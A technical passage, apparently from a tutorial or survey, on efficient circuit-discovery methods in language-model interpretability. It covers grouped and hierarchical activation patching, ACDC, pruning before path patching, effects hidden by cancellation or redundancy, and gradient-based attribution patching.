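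Even when effects add exactly, members of a group can have effects of opposite sign that cancel, leaving the group's total effect below the threshold.

### Three searches with shuffled groups

Kramár and colleagues tested three general methods that rely on the same assumption but do not use the model's structure. In all three, the experimenter finishes by patching the most promising units one at a time to measure their actual effects.

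*Blocks* has one level of grouping.

1. Shuffle all $N$ units and divide them into blocks of size $B$.
2. Patch each block as a whole and record the absolute value of its effect.
3. Take the block with the largest effect, patch its members one by one, and move on to the next block until the budget runs out.

If $k$ units matter, each in a different block, and the rest have no effect, finding them takes $N/B + kB$ patches. The best block size is $\sqrt{N/k}$. Most of the patches go to step 2 if blocks are much smaller than this, and to step 3 if they are much larger. For four important units among GPT-2 small's 2,160 head-position units, blocks of 24 need 90 + 96 = 186 patches. Kramár and colleagues tried block sizes from 2 to 250.

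*Hierarchical* nests blocks inside larger blocks instead of using a single size. It uses a priority queue, a list from which the program always takes the most promising entry.

1. Shuffle the units, build the nested blocks, and put the largest blocks in the queue.
2. Take the block with the highest priority and patch all its members together.
3. If the block contains a single unit, record the effect. Otherwise, add its sub-blocks to the queue, with the block's measured effect as their priority.
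4. Repeat until the queue is empty or the budget runs out.

A GPU evaluates many blocks per batch, including some with low priority, and a sub-block could wait a long time. To limit the delay, Kramár and colleagues never give a sub-block a higher priority than the larger blocks that contain it.

The search splits each block into three. If only one unit matters, a search with branching factor $B$ takes $B \log_B N$ patches, which is smallest at $B = 3$ among whole numbers. For 2,160 units, this means seven levels of three patches, or 21 patches in total. If four units matter, the search takes at most 72. These figures are optimistic because patching one of the largest blocks would overwrite a third of all head-position units at once, and the units' effects are unlikely to add up over so large a change. Starting with smaller blocks, and so using fewer levels, reduces this problem.

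*Subsampling* has no fixed groups.

1. Draw a random set that includes each unit independently with probability $p$, and draw a prompt pair.
2. Patch the whole set and record the effect.
3. After many runs, score each unit by the average effect of the sets that contained it minus the average effect of the sets that did not:

$$\hat{E}(u) = \bar{E}_{\text{with } u} - \bar{E}_{\text{without } u}.$$

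The other members of the sets contribute equally to both averages, apart from sampling noise, because their inclusion doesn't depend on $u$. If effects add up, the score is right on average. Now suppose that each pair of patched units also adds an interaction term $\sigma_{uv}$. A set containing $u$ also contains any given $v$ with probability $p$, so the average score becomes

$$E(u) + p \sum_{v \neq u} \sigma_{uv}.$$

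A smaller $p$ reduces this bias but means each unit appears in fewer runs. With $p = 0.01$, a set drawn from 2,160 units has about 22 members, and 1,000 runs include each unit only about ten times. Kramár and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.03, after larger values had consistently done worse.

### What shuffling changes

Layers and heads are natural groups, and important units tend to cluster in them. The four IOI heads that reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name are all in layers 7 and 8, so a search that starts with whole layers can find them by testing the 24 heads in those two layers. If the 144 heads were instead split randomly into 12 groups of 12, the four would fall into 3.6 groups on average, and the search would have to test about 43 heads.

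Natural groups also avoid one kind of double counting. If head A affects the answer only through a later head B, patching either one has the same effect $e$. Patching both also has effect $e$, since the patch fixes B's output whatever A does, but the separate effects add up to $2e$. Heads in the same layer read the same incoming stream and can't feed each other, so this happens only in groups that span layers, such as shuffled groups.

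A large effect for a natural group, such as layer 9, is also informative in itself, unlike a large effect for a random set of 24 units. Shuffling helps, however, when two heads in the same layer cancel each other, because they will do so in every layer sweep, but a second shuffle will probably separate them.

### How the group methods compared with a plain sweep

Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes that each method needed to find and verify the units with the largest effects. They used Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and searched either MLP neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, each at single positions. The group methods did better than patching every unit in random order but worse than gradient estimates followed by verification. They formed every group by shuffling the units, so the experiments don't show how a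 descent through layers and heads would have ranked.

They still see a use for group methods where gradients may be unreliable, as with whole layers. Granite has 40,960 layer-position units on a 1,024-token prompt, which is a lot to patch one by one. They recommend Blocks for a single prompt pair, because its results are easy to understand, and Subsampling for many pairs.

Blocks and Hierarchical have to patch each group on every prompt pair. One of Kramár and colleagues' test sets has 120 IOI pairs, built from six names, so patching 90 blocks would take 10,800 runs before the experimenter tested any units within a block. Subsampling draws a new prompt pair with each random set of units, so one series of runs averages over both pairs and sets. In 10,800 runs with $p = 0.01$, each unit appears about 108 times, on a mixture of pairs. The number of runs needed depends on how much noise is acceptable,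 not directly on the number of pairs.

Even a plain sweep over many pairs can be arranged to find units with a large effect on most pairs early. Kramár and colleagues alternate between two phases. They first patch every remaining unit on one new pair, then take the units with the largest average effect so far and measure them on all pairs. With 2,160 units and 120 pairs, fully measuring 18 units per round makes both phases take about the same number of runs.

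### Removing edges one at a time

The best-known early automation of circuit search doesn't go from coarse to fine at all. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with every edge in place and works backwards from the output. At each component it tries the incoming edges in turn:

1. Replace the value passing along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
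2. Measure how far the output distribution now is from the full model's, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions).
3. If the divergence rose by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC tests each edge once, so GPT-2 small needs up to 32,491 runs per prompt pair with the edge count used above, as many as a full edge sweep. Unlike the sweep, ACDC judges every edge in the context of all earlier removals, so the edges that remain have been tested together. But each test has to wait for the previous decision, so a GPU can't test many edges in parallel. In *Circuit Condensation*, ACDC took 3.4 to 5.9 hours per run on the two smallest graphs, and the researchers didn't try it on larger ones. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025)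 also says the number of edges tested limits ACDC's use. Syed and colleagues replaced the separate runs with a gradient estimate that needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a year with a later one ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Other results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC recovered hand-made circuits on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence, it scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on the year task. With the metrics that the original studies of these tasks had used, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46. (The hand-made circuits are not fully reliable either, as Conmy and colleagues point out.)

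For IOI, the weaker metric was the logit difference, although it is the best choice for a sweep. In a greedy removal, taking out a head that works against the right answer raises the logit difference, so such heads always pass the test for removal. With KL divergence, a change in either direction counts as damage, but ACDC still kept these heads only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also tried keeping the logit difference close to the full model's 3.55, but during one such run it moved between 1.5 and 5.0, and the decisions became inconsistent.

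The threshold $\tau$ applies to each removal separately, so many small losses can accumulate. After 30,000 removals, the total divergence could in principle approach $30{,}000\,\tau$. Anyone judging an ACDC result should therefore look at the divergence of the final circuit and not only at $\tau$. The order of the tests can matter too. If two edges are redundant, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. (Training masks for units of all sizes together, as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* does, avoids a fixed order.)

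Repeating the removal doesn't necessarily fix this. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. The researchers removed components layer by layer, in alternating backward and forward sweeps, until nothing more changed. The resulting circuits were larger overall than those from the paper's own search method, and two failed on new data where that method's circuits worked.

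### Pruning heads before patching

Accelerated Path Patching, the main proposal in *APP*, shortens the search by discarding heads before any path patching begins. Andersen and colleagues borrow a pruning method called FLAP, which engineers use to shrink models. It scores heads by the size of their weights and activations and needs only a few forward passes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the heads with ordinary FLAP and discard the lowest, stopping just before performance drops sharply.
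2. Do the same with a contrastive version, which multiplies the weights by the difference between clean and corrupted activations.
3. Merge the two sets of surviving heads.
4. Run automatic path patching on the merged set.

The two scores complement each other. The contrastive score keeps heads that become active only on a particular pattern in the text, which ordinary FLAP tends to discard. But it can miss necessary heads that behave the same way on both prompts, such as those that always attend to the previous token.

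Across five tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, the merged sets contained 56% fewer heads than the full models on average. Path patching on these sets took 60% to 93% less time and 2.5 to 15 times fewer operations. The savings can exceed 56% because path patching tests pairs of heads. If the numbers of senders and receivers both fall to 44% of their original values, 19% of the pairs remain.

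The losses vary widely. Averaged over the 20 combinations of task and model, the accelerated circuits restored 70% of the logit difference, compared with 75% for ordinary path patching, and contained 64% of the heads that ordinary path patching had found. In the best cases, nothing important was lost. For predicting gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small, pruning left 48 of the 144 heads, and the final circuit had five heads and performed as well as the ordinary one. For IOI in GPT-2 large, the accelerated circuit restored only 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the ordinary one. The merged set was already missing 47% of the heads in the ordinary circuit, and later patching could not recover them.

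However, a circuit that shares few heads with the ordinary one can still restore as much of the logit difference. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 large, the accelerated search found only a third of the heads in the ordinary circuit, yet its 23 heads restored 80% of the logit difference, while the ordinary circuit's 73 heads restored 74%. Anyone using such a pre-filter should compare how much the circuits restore as well as which heads they share. Running ordinary path patching on one smaller model or task first would give some idea of how many important heads the filter discards.

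## Effects missed when the unit is too large or too small

A coarse-to-fine search discards most of the model without testing the smaller units inside it. In the worked budget for GPT-2 small, nine of the 12 attention blocks fail the first threshold, so the experimenter never patches their 108 heads. This is safe only if every head in a block with a small effect also has a small effect. Conversely, a search over small units can reject every member of a group that the behaviour depends on.

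### Opposite effects inside one layer

Suppose one head in a layer has a patch effect of +2.0, another has −1.9, and the other ten have none, so the layer's effect is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the search discards the layer, including two heads whose effects are about four times the threshold in magnitude.

Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains heads that oppose each other in this way on the IOI task. Head 10.0 (layer 10, head 0) is a name mover, which copies the right name to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. Four other heads in the layer are backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are missing. Wang and colleagues measured all six by removing them from their 26-head circuit after removing certain other heads.

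| Removed from layer 10 | Already removed | Logit difference before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover 10.0 | Name mover 9.9 | 2.26 → 1.91 | −0.35 |
| Negative name mover 10.7 | Negative name mover 11.10 | 3.13 → 4.07 | +0.94 |
| Four backups, one after another | All three name movers | 2.11 → 1.37 | −0.74 |

The three changes add up to −0.15. They start from different states of the circuit, so the sum is not a measurement of layer 10, but it shows how a layer with six relevant heads could look unimportant. The first two changes alone don't cancel, since they add up to +0.59.

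A larger unit can have a smaller effect than one of its parts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with their values from prompts containing three unrelated names. This lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

Effects can also cancel within groups that span several layers. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia models four labelled pairs of digits and a fifth pair to label by the same hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7". In the 410-million-parameter model, eight heads supported the right label and six suppressed it. Removing the eight changed the logit difference by −0.25, removing the six changed it by +0.29, and removing all 14 changed it by 0.00. The suppressing heads did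 affect the answers, since removing them raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Cancellation was this complete in only one of six combinations of model and task. In another, the two effects were −0.99 and +0.21, so patching the whole group would still have revealed an effect.

Some metrics miss negative heads even when the experimenter patches one head at a time. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their test of two standard deviations from the mean. The same head passed when the metric was the logit difference.

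### Averages over positions and prompts

The second step of the descent patches each head at all positions together, so effects with opposite signs can cancel. If a head has an effect of +0.8 at the repeated name and −0.7 at the final token, the combined patch will show an effect of about +0.1. Automated searches over edges often have the same problem because they sum each edge's scores over all positions.

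*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* tested how much this changes a ranking of GPT-2 small's edges on IOI. The researchers used gradients to estimate every edge's effect at every position, and then ranked the edges by three different totals:

- the sum of the absolute scores over all positions and prompts, in which nothing can cancel;
- the absolute value of each prompt's signed sum over positions, added up over prompts, in which positions can cancel;
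- the largest absolute score at any position of each prompt, added up over prompts.

They compared the first ranking with each of the others. As a control, they compared rankings that used the same kind of total on different subsets of the data.

| Part of the ranking | Edges that differ when positions can cancel (control) | Edges that differ when only the largest position counts (control) |
|---|---|---|
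| Top 1% | 17.1% (3.9%) | 17.5% (3.6%) |
| Top 5% | 13.4% (2.4%) | 14.6% (2.1%) |
| Top 10% | 12.1% (2.3%) | 12.4% (2.2%) |

Of the 32,491 edges counted earlier, the top 1% is 325, and cancellation would change about 56 of those. The last column concerns a different error, in which many small effects outrank a large one. An edge that scores 0.05 at each of 15 positions totals 0.75 and ranks above an edge that scores 0.6 at a single position. Because all these scores are gradient estimates, the table shows that the choice of total substantially affects the ranking, but not how many edges with large measured effects a search would miss.

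To fix this, the researchers score every edge separately at each position. Edges inside attention need extra work because a head at one token reads keys and values from other tokens. For each of those keys and values, and for the head's own query, they calculate what the head would output if only that vector came from the corrupted prompt. They then multiply the change in output by the gradient of the metric.

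Prompts of different lengths don't share positions to average over, so the method divides each prompt into the same ordered list of spans, called a schema. In the year-completion task, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another fill the same span. The method sums an edge's scores within each span, then averages the sums over prompts.

Span size matters in the same way as the size of any other unit. When a language model wrote the schema for the year task without being told which tokens mattered, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. Small circuits found with this schema reproduced the studied model's answers less well than those found with a schema that separated the first two digits from the last two. The language model made this split itself once it had a list of the most influential tokens. Scores within a span keep their signs, so positive and negative scores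 can still cancel there, as well as between prompts. The researchers also had to analyse prompts beginning "When Mary and John" separately from those beginning "When John and Mary", because a single schema would have had to put both names into one span.

Averaging over prompts can hide an effect even at a single position. A head with an effect of +1.5 on half the prompts and −1.5 on the other half has an average effect of zero, and taking the absolute value after averaging, as Kramár and colleagues' definition does, still gives zero. In one of Wang's Pythia experiments, removing both groups of heads lowered the average logit difference by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. The removal evidently raised the logit difference on many prompts and lowered it by more in total on others.

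An average can also hide an effect that is rare. A head that contributes 2.0 on 5% of prompts and nothing on the rest averages 0.1, and taking absolute values doesn't change this because nothing cancels. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) avoids the problem by measuring each head only on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect on the output is largest.

### Heads with several roles

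Even a single head can have opposite effects at one position on one prompt. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that continues sequences in some texts and completes acronyms or copies earlier words in others. Suppose that, after a list ending in "Tuesday", such a head adds 1.5 to the logit of "Wednesday" by continuing the sequence and 1.4 to the logit of "Tuesday" by copying. Patching the whole head would change the difference between the two logits by only 0.1.

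Many attention heads seem to have several roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large learned set, to find the ten main features of every head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two things, though whether two features are related is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers also checked this for one head in layer 10 without the autoencoder, by writing a separate dataset for each of its two tasks and removing the layer's heads one at a time.

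Four heads in layers 7 and 8 turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads pass on two signals: which name is repeated (the token signal) and where it first occurred (the position signal). To separate the signals, they kept the four heads as the unit and varied the source prompt. They wrote prompts that kept or inverted the position signal and kept, randomised or inverted the token signal, then patched all four heads together from each prompt. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

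| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If $p$ and $t$ are +1 for an original signal, −1 for an inverted one and 0 for a random one, the logit difference is roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t.$$

The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the token signal. Wang and colleagues patched the four heads together, so the experiment doesn't show whether each head carries both signals. The IOI pair used as the main example so far inverts both signals at once, so it can show that the four heads matter but can't separate their two roles. Each additional kind of source prompt requires only two more runs per prompt, one to store the activations and one to patch them. When no suitable source prompt exists, the alternative is to patch a subspace of the head's output.

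A head's role can also change between tasks. In Wang's experiments, a group of heads suppressed the right answer in a digit-rule task but supported it in an antonym task. A search that averages over several tasks can therefore miss a head that matters in each of them.

### Redundant units

A search over small units fails when several of them can do the same job, because noising any one of them has little effect. For example, when Wang and colleagues removed all three of GPT-2 small's name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a somewhat larger drop on their own prompts, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. To check that the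 backups caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their usual outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

Part of the recovery comes from the negative name movers. They suppress a name that earlier heads already predict strongly, so they suppress it less when those heads are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on IOI to heads 10.7 and 11.10. Head 10.7 can therefore mislead a search whether the units are layers or heads. It offsets name mover 10.0 when an experimenter patches all of layer 10, and it partly compensates for removing the name movers in layer 9.

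Self-repair also occurs outside this task and at the level of whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer can cause another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* tested single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text and found that the model compensates, though not completely, for the loss of many heads in its later layers. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied models trained to reverse or sort sequences. Some early components seemed nearly irrelevant when removed one at a time, but removing them together did 14 times as much damage as the separate results predicted.

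A backup head is even easier to miss than the head it backs up, because removing it while the main head works may change nothing.

### AND, OR and the direction of patching

The two toy circuits described earlier correspond to logical AND, where a component needs both of its inputs, and OR, where it needs only one. The table adds a third case, in which each input contributes half of the output. The output is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

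| Arrangement | Loss from noising A or B alone | Loss from noising both | Gain from denoising A or B alone | Gain from denoising both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuits built from all three arrangements. If a circuit contains both AND and OR, finding its inputs requires patching in both directions, since each direction can miss inputs that the other reveals.

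Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn the disagreement between the two directions into a measurement. For a unit $u$, they define the interaction as

$$I(u) = E_{\text{noise}}(u) - E_{\text{denoise}}(u),$$

where $E_{\text{noise}}$ is the loss from noising the unit and $E_{\text{denoise}}$ is the gain from denoising it. In the table, either input has an interaction of +1 in the AND, −1 in the OR and 0 in the sum. In GPT-2 small, it is negative for name mover 9.9, as one would expect of a head with backups. For head 8.6, which acts on the name movers' queries, it is positive.

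Noising and denoising each miss some heads of the IOI circuit. The backup name movers score low under noising. Denoising the heads that detect a repeated token or pass on the previous token has almost no effect, because their output is useful only if other heads are also working.

How much the two directions disagree depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each effect and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. For GPT-2 small on IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. For GPT-2 medium on IOI, it was as low as 0.15. They show that the interaction, like the one between two edges described earlier, depends on the product of two changes, here the change in the unit and the change in everything that bypasses it. A small edit to the prompt reduces both.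 If an experimenter can run only one direction, using a pair of prompts that differ only slightly makes the choice matter less.

### Windows of layers

When single layers have small effects, researchers can patch several adjacent layers together and slide this window through the model. A 48-layer model has 44 windows of five layers, so the sweep takes about as many runs as patching each layer separately. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study how GPT-2 XL completes facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They concluded that the middle MLP layers contribute most to completing the fact, and that they do so at the last token of the subject.

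Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP by itself, added up the effects within each window of neighbouring layers, and compared this sum with the effect of patching the same layers together. Using Meng and colleagues' noise corruption and probability metric, they found only a weak peak in the single-layer results, near layer 15. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest effect of patching the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum, respectively.

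The layers in a window may jointly produce an effect that none of them can produce alone. Restoring only one MLP also leaves its neighbours writing corrupted information into the residual stream. Both are reasons to use windows, since a single-layer sweep would underestimate the group's effect.

A window can also exaggerate how localised a computation is. Its effect can exceed the sum of its layers' separate effects, and part of this excess may come from the probability metric, which can produce one even when the layers don't interact. The metric can't be the whole explanation, because windows typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across the metrics and corruption methods that Zhang and Nanda tried. With windows, corrupting the subject with noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing it with another subject, though on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement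 gave the sharper peak. Windows also blur the result, because a single important layer raises the effect of all five windows of size five that contain it.

Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and turning to windows of adjacent layers only if the effects are small. A large effect from patching a window applies to the window as a whole, not to the layer at its centre. To test whether adjacency matters, an experimenter can patch the same number of layers scattered through the model and check whether their joint effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects by as much as the window's does.

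### Checks on rejected units

The table lists the extra runs per prompt pair needed to check the earlier GPT-2 small descent, which kept three attention blocks and four heads after 108 patches. These counts apply if the original search used noising.

| Check | Extra runs | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Average the absolute effects as well as the signed ones | 0 | Cancellation between prompts |
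| Split each of the 9 rejected blocks into random halves, three times | 27 | Cancellation between heads |
| Patch all 9 rejected blocks together | 1 | Redundancy between blocks |
| Retest the 32 rejected heads in the kept blocks after removing the 4 kept heads | 33 | Backup heads |
| Repeat the block and head sweeps by denoising | 48 | OR-like arrangements |

The five checks together take 109 runs, doubling the descent's total. That is still a tenth of the 2,160 patches in a full head-position sweep.

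The absolute averages need their own threshold because they are positive even when the signed effects average to zero. If a unit's effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average absolute value is about 0.4. Randomly chosen units of the same size give a baseline. When a unit has a large absolute average but a signed average near zero, the next step is to check whether the sign depends on a feature of the prompts, such as the order of the names.

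If an experimenter divides the 12 heads of a rejected block into random halves, two opposing heads end up in different halves with probability 6/11. Three independent splits separate them at least once with probability $1 - (5/11)^3$, or 91%. Patching one half per split is enough, because if the whole block has an effect of 0.1 and one half has an effect of 2.0, the other half must have an effect of about −1.9.

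In a larger search, it may be practical to split only a sample of the rejected units. The neuron search in Granite 4.1 8B described earlier kept five of 600 MLP-position units and rejected 595. Splitting 30 of the rejected units three times each takes 90 patches. If none of the 30 shows a hidden effect, then with 95% confidence, no more than about 11% of the rejected units contain an opposing pair of neurons. That could still be 65 units, so finding no hidden effects in the sample rules out widespread cancellation but not isolated cases.

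Patching all the rejected units together can reveal that they back each other up. If they back up the kept units instead, the effect may remain small until those units are gone. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, tests for this case:

1. Remove each rejected head by itself and measure how far the model's output distribution moves.
2. Remove all the kept heads and record the new output.
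3. With the kept heads still removed, remove each rejected head again and measure how much further the output moves.
4. Rank the rejected heads by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

On IOI, with the three name movers as the kept heads, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking by the effects from step 1 alone gave 60%, and the best gradient method applied to the intact model gave 67%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads. It also ranks some irrelevant heads highly. Its average precision, which falls when false candidates appear near the top, was 0.557 out of 1. The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, the rankings agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank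 correlation was only 0.12. The method is better for choosing which heads to patch next than for deciding which heads are backups.

Repeating the sweeps by denoising takes more compute than any other check in the table, but it requires no guess about which units belong together. Units that pass in either direction should stay in the search. Where the two directions disagree strongly, a negative interaction suggests looking for a backup, and a positive one suggests looking for the other units that this one depends on.

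## Estimating every patch effect from gradients

A coarse-to-fine search can miss a unit whose effect doesn't show up in its group. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, instead scores every unit, down to single neurons at single positions. Each score estimates the unit's patch effect under the assumption that the model responds linearly to the patch. The experimenter then patches the highest-scoring units directly, a step called verification.

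### The formula

For a unit $u$, let $f(a)$ be the metric when the model runs on the destination prompt with the unit's activation set to $a$. Setting an activation to the value it already has changes nothing, so the patch effect is exactly

$$E(u) = f(u(x_s)) - f(u(x_d)).$$

Let $\delta = u(x_s) - u(x_d)$ be the change that the patch makes. A Taylor expansion around the unpatched value gives

$$E(u) = \nabla f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots,$$

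where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\hat{E}(u) = \big(u(x_s) - u(x_d)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial\, m(M(x_d))}{\partial u}.$$

The score is the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. The gradient comes from the clean run for noising and from the corrupted run for denoising.

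*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) identifies the quadratic term as the main source of error. This term shrinks with the square of the change, as does the interaction between two patches, so the estimate should be more reliable for patches that make small changes.

The choice of site can affect a gradient estimate even when it doesn't change the result of a direct patch. Kramár and colleagues score each MLP neuron after its activation function. Patching the neuron before or after that function has the same effect on the output, but the metric is closer to linear in the value after it.

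### Why three passes are enough

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the destination prompt, store the activations and calculate the metric.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric to obtain its gradient with respect to every activation.
4. For each unit, multiply the difference between the two stored activations by the gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products.

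The backward pass works from the output towards the input. Each step uses the derivatives from the previous one, so the pass produces the gradients for all units along the way. One run is enough because every patch in a sweep starts from the same unpatched run.

The total compute is roughly that of four forward passes, with the backward pass accounting for two. About half of the backward pass goes to parameter gradients, which attribution patching doesn't use. Switching them off reduces the total to about three. The calculations below use the four-pass figure.

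The method needs more memory than a sweep because the backward pass requires the values from the destination run to compute the slope of each nonlinear step. In Granite 4.1 8B, a 1,024-token prompt has 524 million neuron-position values, which take about 1 GB at 16 bits each. Storing them for both prompts, plus their gradients, takes about 3 GB. The attention patterns of all 1,280 heads would add 2.7 GB per run if the software keeps them. The model's weights take 16 GB, so all this fits on a large GPU, but a batch of several long prompts may not. To save memory, the software can compute each layer's scores as soon as the backward pass reaches it and then discard the gradients. It can also store only the input to each layer and recompute the rest, which adds about one forward pass.

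### A good estimate and a bad one

Suppose that a head adds 4 to the logit difference if it attends fully to one token and nothing if it ignores that token. With everything else fixed, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid function of a single number, the attention score $a$, so

$$f(a) = \frac{4}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

| Patch changes $a$ from | Slope at the start | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
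|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| −6 to 2 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 3.51 |
| 2 to −6 | 0.42 | −3.36 | −3.51 |

The first estimate is only 4% too low. The second is a severe false negative, because the curve is almost flat at −6 and the slope there doesn't reflect the steep section further on. This problem is called saturation. The third patch reverses the second, and its estimate is close partly by luck, since the slope at 2 happens to be near the average slope over the interval.

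An experimenter who has saved the intermediate values from both forward passes can estimate the effects of patching in the opposite direction with one more backward pass, so searching in both directions takes little extra compute.

### Scores of parts add up to the score of the whole

The formula is a sum over coordinates, so we can split it up in any way. A head's score over all positions is the sum of its scores at each position, an attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and an MLP's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. After the three passes, we can go from layers to heads to neurons without running the model again.

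As Nanda points out, the sums are only valid within a layer. The gradient for a head in layer 7 includes the head's effect through layer 8, so adding the scores of heads in both layers would count that effect twice.

Coarse scores hide opposing effects that cancel, just as coarse patches do. Gradients provide the head scores anyway, so there is no reason to filter by layer first. The safest approach is to rank units at the finest granularity of interest. If a ranking of layers is also useful, it can be computed by summing the absolute values of the unit scores within each layer. But even the finest unit may combine opposing effects, such as a head with two roles.

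Kramár and colleagues guard against cancellation between prompts by taking the absolute value of the estimated effect on each prompt pair before averaging. But they define the true effect as the absolute value of the average. A unit that helps on half the pairs and hurts on the other half can therefore rank high on the estimate but show almost no average effect when patched.

A group's gradient score always equals the sum of its members' scores, so the scores can't reveal interactions. The check used in the descent, comparing a group's effect with the sum of its members' effects, therefore doesn't work when both numbers are gradient estimates. To restore it, the experimenter can patch each attention block directly, which takes 12 runs per pair in GPT-2 small, and compare each block's effect with the summed scores of its heads.

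The estimates also miss the same interactions that patching one unit at a time misses. When a component needs two inputs together, the slope with respect to either one can be zero, just as denoising either one alone has no effect. Nanda suggests patching in the units already known to matter and calculating the gradients again from the patched run. This greatly reduces the compute needed to search for pairs. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, but patching each of the 144 heads in turn and running a backward pass each time would score every pair using about as much compute as 430 forward passes.

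### Scoring edges

Gradient estimates save even more runs for edges because there are so many of them. Sun compared 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, whose graph has over 79,000 edges. Patching every edge on just one prompt pair of each kind would take about 5 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed and colleagues, applies the same approximation to the connection between a sender $s$ and a receiver $r$:

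$$\hat{E}(s \to r) = \big(s(x_s) - s(x_d)\big)^{\top} g_r.$$

Here $s(x_s)$ and $s(x_d)$ are what the sender adds to the residual stream on the source and destination prompts. The vector $g_r$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the stream, counting only the influence that passes through the receiver's input.

Since every vector in the formula has the width of the residual stream, one matrix product per position scores all edges. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receivers, which gives a table of 69,865 entries. Of these, 32,491 are real edges, and the rest pair a receiver with a sender that comes too late to reach it. On the 15-token IOI prompt, filling in the table takes $1.6 \times 10^9$ operations, a little under half as many as a forward pass. Scoring Granite's 1.27 million edges takes about as much computation as 1.3 forward passes.

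Memory can be a bigger problem. Granite has 1,321 senders, and storing the change in each one's output over 1,024 tokens takes 11 GB at 16 bits per value.

Syed and colleagues average each edge's absolute score over prompt pairs and keep the top $k$ edges as the circuit. This method can't use ACDC's usual metric, the KL divergence from the unpatched model, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing is patched, so every gradient there is zero.

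### A weak fit and a good ranking

Gradient estimates can be inaccurate even for a change as small as patching one edge. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with measured effects on the docstring task, the two correlated only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. For the worst outliers, as the edge's value moved from clean to corrupted, the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the effect.

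Yet the same scores recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, measured by the area under the ROC curve. On the third, ACDC with KL divergence did better.

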